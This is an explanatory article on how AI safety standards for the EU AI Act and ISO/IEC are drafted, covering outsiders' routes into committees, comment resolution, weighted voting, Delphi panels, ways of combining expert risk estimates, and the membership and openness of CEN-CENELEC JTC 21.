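# How outside communities and domain experts take part in writing AI safety standards

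## How is an AI safety standard written, and where can outsiders take part?

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements or guidance for building, testing or running AI systems, to prevent harm. Committees of specialists write these standards. Most specialists on the main European AI committee are company employees, according to *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a discussion paper for which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed some committee members.

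Other people have reasons to take part. Domain experts, such as radiologists, virologists and bank supervisors, know the field where a system operates or could do harm. Affected communities are the people a system acts on, whether or not they use it, such as job applicants whose CVs a program ranks. Trade unions and civil society organisations speak for some of these groups, and members of the public sometimes want a say too.

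In 2024 the European Union passed its AI Act, which sets broad duties for "high-risk" systems and leaves the detail to technical standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the bill's requirement that a biometric identification system have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Engineers cannot test a product against that phrase until someone replaces it with numbers or procedures. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

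### Four kinds of document

Formal consensus standards come from standards bodies, organisations that run an official procedure for agreeing on them. ISO and IEC do this worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC do it for Europe. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain, which appoint experts and cast their country's vote. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest. It does not require unanimity, so a committee can go ahead over an objection that it has heard and tried to settle. National bodies must adopt a finished European standard unaltered, but companies are free not to follow it.

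Some European standards carry more legal weight. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left technical details to standards, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard to support a law, the standards bodies draft it, and the Commission checks the result. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the document, known as a harmonised standard, in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then counts as meeting the law's matching requirements, which is called the presumption of conformity. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show in some other way that it complies.

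CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for AI standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the Official Journal reference for EN 18286, which covers quality management for high-risk AI systems.

Government agencies also publish voluntary frameworks outside this formal procedure. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organisation has to follow it only if something else, such as a contract with a customer, requires it. NIST also contributes to formal standards, recently through "zero drafts", which are detailed proposals that it writes from public input and submits to a standards body.

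A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. Under the AI Act, companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, can choose to sign an EU code and use it to show that they meet their duties, though signing gives them no presumption of conformity. The commitments can be quite specific. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one that requires a company to allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

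Volunteer groups and consortia produce benchmarks (fixed tests for comparing systems) and lists of controls (specific measures that an organisation must or should take to reduce a risk). OWASP, a community of security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, with countermeasures. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, publishes safety benchmarks. These benchmarks and lists have no legal force, and their influence depends on developers, customers and auditors choosing to use them.

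### The ways in

An outsider can reach these documents by several routes, which differ in how much they allow.

| Way in | Who can use it | What it allows | Vote on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| National committee | People and organisations that a national standards body accepts | Drafting, commenting, shaping the country's position | Through the country's vote |
| Liaison status | Organisations that a committee admits, such as trade union federations | Attending meetings, commenting on drafts | No |
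| Invited expert | A person whom the drafters ask for help on a topic | Advising, sometimes drafting | Usually no |
| Public comment | Anyone, while a draft is open | Sending comments for the drafters to consider | No |
| Open membership | Anyone willing to do the work, in many volunteer groups | Writing and editing directly | Depends on the group |

Formal standards use the first four. Agencies rely mostly on public comment and invited experts, and open membership is typical of volunteer groups.

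### One rule, from proposal to publication

The rule that an AI system must log its actions shows how the formal route works. A log is a record of events, such as a prediction, an error or a human override, that lets someone reconstruct afterwards what the system did. In the current European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, numbered prEN 18229-1, a system must have the "technical capability to automatically record events throughout its life cycle". ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

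CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 24970, is a second, international draft on logging, which the European bodies are processing in parallel with ISO. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO and CEN avoid duplicate work under a 1991 agreement. The international text supplies the technical specification, and the European text links it to the AI Act.

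Separate groups handle the European draft and the international text, so outsiders have more groups to follow. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page assigns the European draft to a German committee on trustworthiness and to one JTC 21 working group. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page assigns the international text to a different German committee, a different JTC 21 working group and an international group above both. A German hospital association that cared about logging would have to follow all five groups.

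The work starts with a proposal. ISO registered its logging project on 15 March 2024, according to a copy of the record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, and DIN dates the European project to 20 March. Outsiders can sometimes comment even this early. The page for BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* has a form for comments on the proposal and shows nine of them. Getting a new topic onto the European agenda is harder. In September 2025 the board that oversees the CEN and CENELEC programme postponed the registration of any AI proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reported. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)

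Next, a working group writes a working draft. National bodies appoint most of the group's experts, so outsiders usually join through a seat on a national committee. Public funding can help them take part. One contributor to the European text held a fellowship from StandICT, an EU-funded scheme that pays specialists to participate. According to that contributor's notice, StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), the working draft went to national experts on 12 November 2024, with comments due by 10 December.

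Four weeks is short for an organisation that has to consult its members, and much is still undecided at this stage. For example, in November 2024 the document was a general framework of high-level requirements for trustworthy AI. The text that went to public enquiry in 2026, under the same project number, is a first part that covers only logging.

At the committee stage, the draft goes to the whole committee. Two other JTC 21 drafts reached an internal ballot in June 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, a trade union task force from ETUC met on 13 June, reviewed both drafts and sent joint comments to the working group. The drafters then began comment resolution, in which they accept, modify or reject each comment.

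In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. In the international logging draft, log entries "should" carry timestamps, but any timestamp "shall" be accurate enough for its purpose. A commenter who wanted timestamps in every log would ask to change the first "should" to "shall".

ETUC has liaison status and is one of the four Annex III organisations, EU-funded bodies that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. In a talk to committee officers, ETUC (2026) noted that the national bodies vote and that it does not have an expert for each of the 34 member countries. It described its formal right to give an opinion on a draft as nice to have but with "limited teeth", and added that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate.

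The Commission now assesses whether a requested draft could qualify as a harmonised standard before the public sees it, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The draft then goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national standards body. For the quality management standard, this took twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Countries could vote and comment, while 17 partner and liaison organisations could only comment, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

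The European logging draft entered this stage on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date in its project record. Voting on the international draft ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. A public comment period may draw no comments. Lithuania accepted public comments on the international draft from 28 November to 25 January, and its page for the CEN text shows an undated count of zero.

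After the enquiry, the drafters resolve the comments, and the national bodies normally vote once more on a final text. The international draft on logging had reached this stage by June 2026. European AI standards may skip this last vote, because CEN and CENELEC have allowed direct publication after a positive enquiry vote, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. If they publish directly, the enquiry is also a national committee's last chance to vote against the text. The project record for the European logging standard gives a publication date of May 2027.

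If the Commission cites the published standard in the Official Journal, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it does not satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Outsiders whose arguments failed in committee can still raise them with a national government or members of the European Parliament.

### Why drafters ask outsiders

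The most obvious reason to involve outsiders is that drafters do not know enough. In the introduction to the international logging draft, the committee concedes that developers and stakeholders "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". For example, if nurses often override a hospital alarm, a software engineer will think to log each override, but a nurse will know that the reason matters more. An override during a false alarm and an override during a staff shortage need different fixes.

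Another reason is that standards contain value judgements. The European logging draft ties several duties to situations in which an AI system "presents a risk", which it defines as possible harm beyond what is "considered reasonable and acceptable". The drafters copied the phrase from a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks. It does not specify who decides what is reasonable and acceptable, and no measurement can settle that.

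The same draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even when the person concerned is unaware of it, so a company that waits for complaints will miss some of the harm it is supposed to look for. Where harm would be irreversible, the draft requires companies to keep logs until someone can identify the harm. Longer storage helps an injured person prove what happened, but it also keeps more personal data on a server, and in a workplace the logs may double as a record of the staff. Engineers can estimate the cost of storage, but staff have at least as good a claim to say how much surveillance is acceptable for the sake of traceability.

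The Ada Lovelace Institute argued more generally that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret human rights law, but that the AI Act still leaves political decisions to them. Its evidence is limited, because it spoke to a small number of people and wrote its paper before the Act passed. The institute thought that more seats for civil society would bring in more viewpoints but were unlikely to supply the legal and political guidance that the drafters lacked. It therefore also suggested that the Commission write some specifications itself.

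Legitimacy matters more once a standard has legal effects. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, relied on that judgment in a complaint to the European Ombudsman. The group argued that people who write rules with legal effect should have to disclose whom they work for, and that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record for the European Commission (2026) reply. She still called for more openness two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

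Another argument for including outsiders is that a voluntary standard works only if people use it, and hospitals, inspectors and unions may be more willing to use one they helped write. This is a plausible reason to include the people who will apply a standard, but they are a narrower group than everyone it affects.

### The case for leaving it to the builders

Many people in standardisation see a standard as a technical tool that should be written by those who build the systems, so they regard all this as a misunderstanding. The Commission leaned this way in its reply to the Ombudsman, describing standardisation as a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". It wrote that its own role is to make sure that the procedure follows EU law and that the content matches the legislation. Within those limits, it has no power to interfere with the technical substance.

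The argument has a democratic side that its critics tend to overlook. Elected legislators have already debated the political questions and written the answers into the essential requirements. A committee that reopened those questions would replace a parliament's decision with the views of whoever attended. Adding campaigners would not fix this, because they are not elected either.

Builders also know what is feasible, while people who have never run an AI system may ask for records that it cannot produce. The drafters of the international text acknowledge that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. Builders have to implement the standard, whereas an outsider can demand a control that others must pay for. Resolving comments also takes time, and ETUC's December 2025 newsletter reported that JTC 21 had set strict time limits for it to keep to its delivery calendar. The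 logging draft was already late by then, although nothing in its record suggests that outsiders caused the delay.

The strength of this argument depends on whether legislators settled the political questions before the drafting began. Much of a standard raises no political questions, or only ones that legislators had already settled. The international logging draft, for example, recommends a particular ISO format for dates and times, and no union or patient group needs a view on that. But the law left the drafters to decide what "appropriate level of accuracy" and "reasonable and acceptable" mean, and the drafters have left some of that choice to companies. Under the European logging draft, each company must work out for itself what level of traceability suits its system's purpose. Where a standard does this, keeping outsiders off the committee leaves a political decision to the company.

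### What an outsider knows, and what an outsider can decide

"Outsider" covers people with very different claims to be heard. In their 2002 article "The Third Wave of Science Studies", the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans accepted that technical decisions needed a wider circle of participants and asked how far it should extend. They answered by distinguishing kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it, while people with interactional expertise cannot do the work but have learned enough of the language to hold a serious conversation with those who can.

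People can be experts without formal qualifications. Collins and Evans discussed the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, whom the sociologist Brian Wynne had studied after fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached their hills in 1986. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how the land behaved, but the government's scientists made poor use of that knowledge. Collins and Evans considered the farmers experts without certificates and thought the phrase "lay expertise" was confusing.

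For AI standards, this puts a radiologist and a warehouse worker in similar positions. The radiologist can contribute knowledge of scans, and the worker whose shifts a program sets may know better than anyone how the program behaves on a night when half the staff are ill. Neither is likely to know machine learning, and neither will have much influence in a working group without some interactional expertise in both engineering and the language of standards, where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ETUC's remark about professional standardisers is partly about how long that language takes to learn.

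The worker also has a stake in the system, which the radiologist may lack. Collins and Evans distinguished having a stake from having expertise. People a system acts on have a claim to a political say in whether and how others may use it, but being acted on does not by itself teach them how it works. Some people in an affected community have watched a system closely for years, while others with just as much at stake have never heard of it. A committee that invites one person from such a community should be clear whether it wants that person's knowledge or the community's consent, because one person can share what they know but can rarely consent for everyone else.

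Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes. Her paper "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969) ranks eight forms of participation, as rungs of a ladder, by how much they let people without power affect the outcome. She did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as real participation, because their purpose is to educate or soothe people. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, degrees of tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but those in charge still decide. Citizens gain a real share in the decision only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

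On Arnstein's ladder, the formal routes seem to give outsiders modest influence. A public enquiry is consultation, though slightly better than the kind Arnstein had in mind, because the drafters have to deal with each comment. Liaison status resembles placation, since liaisons can join discussions and advise but not vote. A place on a national committee can come closer to partnership if the committee negotiates its position and the newcomers are not a permanent minority.

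This does not mean that every standard should move up the ladder. Arnstein wrote about neighbourhoods deciding on their own housing and schools, where the citizens were a definite group with an obvious claim to govern. A logging standard affects patients, drivers and job applicants in more than thirty countries, and it is much less clear who would exercise control on their behalf. Arnstein also recognised that the ladder was simplified because it set the powerless against the powerful as if each were a single group, and she thought a realistic version might need 150 rungs.

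## How are many opinions turned into one requirement?

A logging standard can contain only one rule on timestamps, even when people ask for different ones. Committees usually settle such conflicts by working through written comments and then voting. Some groups instead use the Delphi method, in which they survey experts over several rounds. Where a requirement depends on a probability, someone also has to combine the experts' estimates. These procedures can produce different answers from the same opinions, and they give some people more influence than others.

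### Comment resolution

People who comment on a formal draft fill in a table, with one row for each comment. They name the clause, describe the problem and write out the wording they want instead. They also mark the comment as general, technical or editorial. The last column stays blank for the drafters' decision. A hospital group's request for a firmer rule on timestamps might end up like this invented row:

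| Clause | Comment (technical) | Proposed change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Without a time, an investigator cannot tell whether a nurse overrode the alarm before or after it failed. | Replace "should" with "shall" | Accepted in part: "shall" for human overrides, "should" for other events |

The working group that wrote the draft usually handles the comments on it. In ISO and IEC, the committee's secretariat compiles the comments on a committee draft within four weeks of the deadline, and the committee must respond to every one (ISO/IEC, 2026). Any two participating countries that disagree with the plan for taking the draft forward can force a meeting about it. In Europe, the technical committee can delegate the comments to a working group but must approve the outcome. If it holds a meeting to resolve comments, it must help commenters take part as far as possible, for example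 online (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

A one-line rejection still counts as a response, though, and drafters have a reason to prefer it. If an enquiry draft wins its vote and the drafters make no technical changes, the committee can publish it without another vote. Accepting a technical change normally means a further vote, which takes at least six weeks in ISO and IEC and eight in Europe. CEN and CENELEC have relaxed this rule for AI standards, but under the ordinary rules each round of improvements further delays a committee that is already running late.

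If the committee rejects a proposal, the commenter can try again on the next draft until the final vote. At that stage the text is closed to technical changes, and the committee keeps any comments for the next review, which may be five years away.

Someone who objects to a whole approach can also declare what ISO and IEC call sustained opposition. The objector has to raise the objection at a minuted meeting and maintain it, and it has to come from "an important part of the concerned interest". The committee's leaders decide case by case whether an objection qualifies. For a standard on hiring software, they would have to judge whether job applicants are an important interest and whether anyone at the meeting speaks for them. Sustained opposition can't veto a standard, even when the leaders recognise it. The European rules are similar, but also require committees to record sustained opposition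 from partner organisations, which have no vote.

The remaining options depend on a national standards body. It can vote against the draft, but in ISO and IEC a negative vote counts only if it comes with technical reasons, and no country may make a yes vote conditional on changes. It can also appeal within eight weeks of a decision. An appeal about a draft has to involve a question of principle or content that could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC, so a patient group's lost argument over one "should" would probably not qualify. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote.

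This process favours people with time. A company with full-time standards staff can send eighty rows of replacement wording and attend every meeting where the drafters discuss them. A charity that sends a two-page letter explaining why the draft worries its members may make a better point, but someone else has to turn the letter into a clause.

### Voting

A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count, and each country has one vote whatever its size.

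European votes also take account of each country's size. CEN requires yes votes from 55% of the countries voting, and those countries must have at least 65% of the voting countries' combined population. CENELEC requires a simple majority of countries and 71% of a weighted vote, in which each country has a fixed weight, from 3 for Malta to 29 for Germany. When the Commission has requested the standard, both bodies count the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for only the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

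Suppose all 34 countries vote on a requested AI standard and only Germany, France and Italy vote against it. The ISO/IEC row shows what would happen if the same countries voted under the international rule.

| Count | Countries in favour | Weighted share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, 34 countries | 91% | Not used | Passes |
| CEN, all 34 members | 91% | 66.4% of population (65% needed) | Passes |
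| CEN, 29 EEA members | 90% | 53.7% of population (65% needed) | Fails |
| CENELEC, all 34 members | 91% | 78.9% of weights (71% needed) | Passes |
| CENELEC, 29 EEA members | 90% | 73.9% of weights (71% needed) | Passes |

The three objecting countries have 211 million people, about a third of the 628 million in all 34 countries, so the draft just passes CEN's first count. The second count leaves out Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia, which all voted yes and together have 172 million people. The objecting countries then have 46% of the remaining 456 million people, so the draft fails, although nine in ten countries support it.

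A draft that passes one count and fails the other in this way is "pending". CEN's *Voting policy* gives the committee two weeks to discuss it, and then CEN's Technical Board tries to reach agreement. If the board cannot agree, its EEA members decide by weighted vote, so the draft would fail if the three countries still opposed it. The procedure is less strict at the enquiry stage, where CEN advises the committee to discuss the objections along with the other comments and then hold the final vote.

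In a joint committee such as JTC 21, each draft follows the rules of the body leading the work on it. The same votes could therefore pass a draft under CENELEC's rules and leave it pending under CEN's.

Groups of either large or small countries can block a draft. In CEN's EEA count, Germany and France together fall just short of a blocking minority by population, but adding Austria would be enough. The 14 smallest EEA members, with about 9% of the population, could also block a draft, because the other 15 make up only 52% of the countries, too few to approve it.

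National votes also hide disagreement within a country. A member can only approve, disapprove or abstain, according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*. If a German committee splits nine to seven and Germany votes yes, its vote is still weighted by the country's full population of 83.5 million, and the seven who lost have no effect on the European count. Voting therefore favours whichever side prevails in the national committees, especially those of populous countries. A union federation with few experts could gain more from one seat on the German committee than from several on the committees of smaller countries.

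### The Delphi method

A Delphi study, unlike a vote, gives experts a reason to reconsider their opinions. They first answer the same questions separately and anonymously. The organisers then show them the group's answers and reasons, and they answer again. Anonymity should make it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the rest. Many medical guidelines come from Delphi studies.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues assembled a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, participants needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job in an AI laboratory or a think tank, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. The team invited people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, advertised through professional networks and let people put themselves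 forward.

The panel answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the first round, the experts rated 24 risks, such as fraud and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and could explain their ratings. They rated most aspects only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. Before the second and third rounds, the organisers sent them the written explanations, with names removed, and charts of everyone's ratings. The experts could then change their answers.

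Organisers of a Delphi study should define agreement before they see the answers, or they can choose a definition that gives them the result they want. For ratings on a five-point scale, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60% to equal it.

In an invented example of that rule, a panel of ten experts uses a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (essential) to rate how important it is for nurses to record a reason each time they override an alarm.

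| Round | Ratings | Within one point of the median | On the median | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | No |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | No |
| 3 | 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Yes |

After the first round, the two panellists who gave the lowest ratings explain that typing a reason during an emergency would delay treatment. The organisers reword the item so that nurses can add the reason by the end of the shift, and most of the panel moves to 4. The second round still fails, because the result is exactly 60% and the rule requires more than 60%. If the organisers had required only that 70% of the panel choose 4 or 5, they could have stopped after the second round.

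One expert's rating stays at 2 throughout, and the drafters will not learn of that objection unless the organisers pass it on. The drafters also have to decide whether a median of 4 justifies a "shall" or a "should", because the panel did not say.

The real panel agreed most often at the ends of the scale. It met the rule in 81% of cases where its median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where the median was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap is arithmetic, because a median of 5 out of 5 means about half the panel already chose 5, so not many more need to choose it to pass 60%.

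Some disagreements would remain after any number of Delphi rounds. Saeri and colleagues point out that how exposed a group is to a risk is largely a factual question, which better evidence could settle. Who should be responsible for the risk depends partly on values. A Delphi study can show drafters whether a disagreement is about facts or values, but it does not give the panel any special authority on questions of value.

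Dropouts can also make a group look more united, if people with minority views are more likely to leave. Fifty-eight of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. The organisers filled in each person's earlier answers to save time. This made it easy to keep an old answer, so it may have made the experts look less united.

The method favours the views of the people chosen for the panel. This panel judged that AI users and affected people were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but a warehouse worker managed by an AI system would not have met the entry criteria on that experience alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. In addition, 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

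### Combining probabilities

Some requirements depend on a number. Suppose a standard forbids a company from releasing a system if the yearly chance of a particular serious harm is above 5%. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so the company asks three experts, who answer 1%, 5% and 20%.

The plain average is (1 + 5 + 20) ÷ 3, or 8.7%, so the system fails.

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The three answers become odds of 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 1 to 4. Multiplying them together gives 1 to 7,524, and the cube root of that, their geometric mean, is about 1 to 19.6, which is a probability of 4.9%. The system now passes, although the experts' answers are the same. The median answer is exactly 5%, so if the standard used the median, the result would depend on whether it forbids "more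 than 5%" or "5% or more".

Both averages have a reasonable defence. If one of the experts is right and the company has no idea which, the plain average is the correct chance of harm. The geometric mean is better when all the experts learn the same new fact, because a test result that doubles each expert's odds also doubles the combined odds, which is not true of the plain average.

The two methods also differ in which experts most influence the result. If the most worried expert moves from 20% to 60%, the plain average rises from 8.7% to 22%, while the geometric method's result rises from 4.9% to 8.5%. If the least worried expert instead moves from 1% to 0.01%, the plain average hardly changes, but the geometric method's result falls from 4.9% to 1.1%. A company that chose its method after seeing the estimates could often choose whether it met the limit, so a standard with a limit like this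 should also specify how to combine the estimates.

### Expert estimates of AI risk

Researchers have recently used expert panels to estimate AI risks, and they have combined the answers in different ways. Saeri and colleagues reported averages. Under a business-as-usual scenario, their panel gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The uncertainty range around that figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the team estimated the average, not how much the experts disagreed. The team reports that the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophes were.

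The panel put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. With practical safety measures in place, five stayed above that level, at 11% or 12%. Saeri and colleagues used 10% only as a reference point for comparing risks, and they warned that small changes in their definitions could move a risk across it. A few very high answers can also raise an average, so some of those five risks might have been below 10% if measured by the median.

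A panel on biological risk reported medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It rose to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A median doesn't show how widely the answers varied, and it could be 0.3% even if a third of the experts had answered 10%.

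Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) broke the problem into smaller questions in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage in one type of attack. They gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. The researchers then mixed the experts' results, which works much like a plain average if every expert counts equally.

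The experts differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. They also differed more when they had to imagine AI systems that could do harder tasks. This is a problem for setting limits, because limits matter most for more capable systems. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact figures for decisions, and published them mainly so that experts could find out where they disagreed.

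The choice of panel members also matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions, predicted the results of a randomised trial on whether language models help with laboratory work better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. This was only one trial, but it suggests that knowing a field and estimating probabilities in it are different skills. A standards committee may want virologists to explain how an attack could happen and forecasters to estimate how likely it is. The two groups sometimes agree. Six domain experts and five superforecasters gave similar median estimates when they reviewed the risk model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

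That model estimates that certain AI capabilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, and converts the increase into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. A regulator could set a risk limit as a maximum number of additional expected deaths. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that, in practice, AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. They add safeguards when an AI model can do a certain dangerous task, without estimating how likely or how bad the harm would be.

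*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the companies' safety policies and found that no company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm would be too high. The review also found that no company had documented how it set its limits, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on them.

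## Who writes the standards for the EU's AI Act, and how open is the committee?

CEN and CENELEC created JTC 21 in June 2021, almost two years before the Commission formally asked them for AI standards. By January 2025 the committee had more than 200 registered experts. The public can find out which standards the experts are drafting, but not which companies, ministries or charities they work for. This secrecy has led to two conflicting counts of the membership and a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Most of the standards are late, so the boards above JTC 21 have moved some of the drafting into smaller groups.

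### How people join

JTC 21's online platform lists each expert under the national standards body that appointed them but does not show their employer, so someone reading the list may be unable to tell a professor from an engineer at a large software company.

The experts work in five groups. One advises on strategy, and the other four cover operations (such as risk management), engineering (such as datasets and bias), foundational and societal matters, and cybersecurity. The whole committee also meets in plenary. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, according to the December 2025 issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*. At least 12 of the 34 voting countries therefore had nobody registered.

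Campaigners can take part through a national delegation or an organisation, but only delegation members can influence a country's vote. In Copenhagen, representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, sat in their national delegations. Equinet, a network of public equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, attended as organisations.

Liaison status is also open to industry. In 2025 JTC 21 granted it to AIRISE, a group of 14 organisations from 11 countries that promotes AI in manufacturing, according to ETUC's September 2025 newsletter. A long list of liaisons is therefore weak evidence that affected communities have a voice.

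Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law to the drafters but neither write the text nor vote, according to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. They still have considerable influence, because the Commission decides whether to cite the finished standard. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft for the AI Act and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. Under their checklist, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, so a phrase like "reasonable and acceptable" might not be precise enough.

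The Commission's review also matters when JTC 21 considers a text from ISO and IEC, where the four Annex III organisations say they find it harder to contribute. One such text, ISO/IEC 42001, covers AI management systems. The Commission ruled that this standard could not support the AI Act's article on quality management, partly because "risk" in the standard means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring program that quietly rejects older applicants may pose little risk to the company that uses it but a serious risk to the applicants. JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286, to meet the Act's requirements.

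### The four EU-funded organisations

The Annex III organisations are named after an annex to the EU's standardisation regulation (1025/2012). The regulation requires the European standards bodies to encourage the groups these organisations represent to take part. All four organisations have people following JTC 21.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grants | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
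| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on operational matters |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Follows the work, apparently without joining technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the Inclusiveness Task Group and is active in several working groups |

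The grant figures come from the European Commission, and the grants cover all standardisation, from toys to machinery. Divided among the 34 member countries, ETUC's grant is less than €11,000 per country a year. That would not pay for one full-time expert in each country, even if ETUC spent all of it on AI.

The Commission's evaluation of the regulation found that EU funding mostly offset the costs of the work these four organisations already do. It does not show that they can afford to attend every meeting that matters to their members. It also reported that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of standardisation skills still held them back. The organisations also thought that patchy participation at national level weakened their influence in Europe.

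None of the four has a vote, but they can hold leadership posts, and the Commission consults them before it requests a standard. SBS has the most prominent post. It leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (checking whether a system meets the requirements), which gives it some control over how the work proceeds. But SBS represents small firms. If a union asked for longer storage of logs, a small developer might object to the cost at least as strongly as a large one.

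Consumer and rights groups also get funding from other sources. ANEC has developed a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights, and presented it at a public webinar in October 2025. The European AI & Society Fund supported the webinar, according to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter. Such help is useful because fundamental rights are a new subject for product standards. In its request, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on these rights, and it requires a report every six months on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part.

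### The Inclusiveness Task Group

JTC 21 set up its Inclusiveness Task Group in January 2023, after SBS and ETUC proposed it. The group meets monthly. An ETUC representative has chaired it from the start, and ANEC has since supplied a co-chair. The Commission, SBS and some civil society organisations take an active part, along with a few people from industry.

The group's most visible product is a newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman and is the closest thing outsiders have to public minutes. Readers can learn how many comments a draft received, when an enquiry will close and which working group wants more help, but not who argued for what, because CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to be shared outside the bodies that cooperate in their work.

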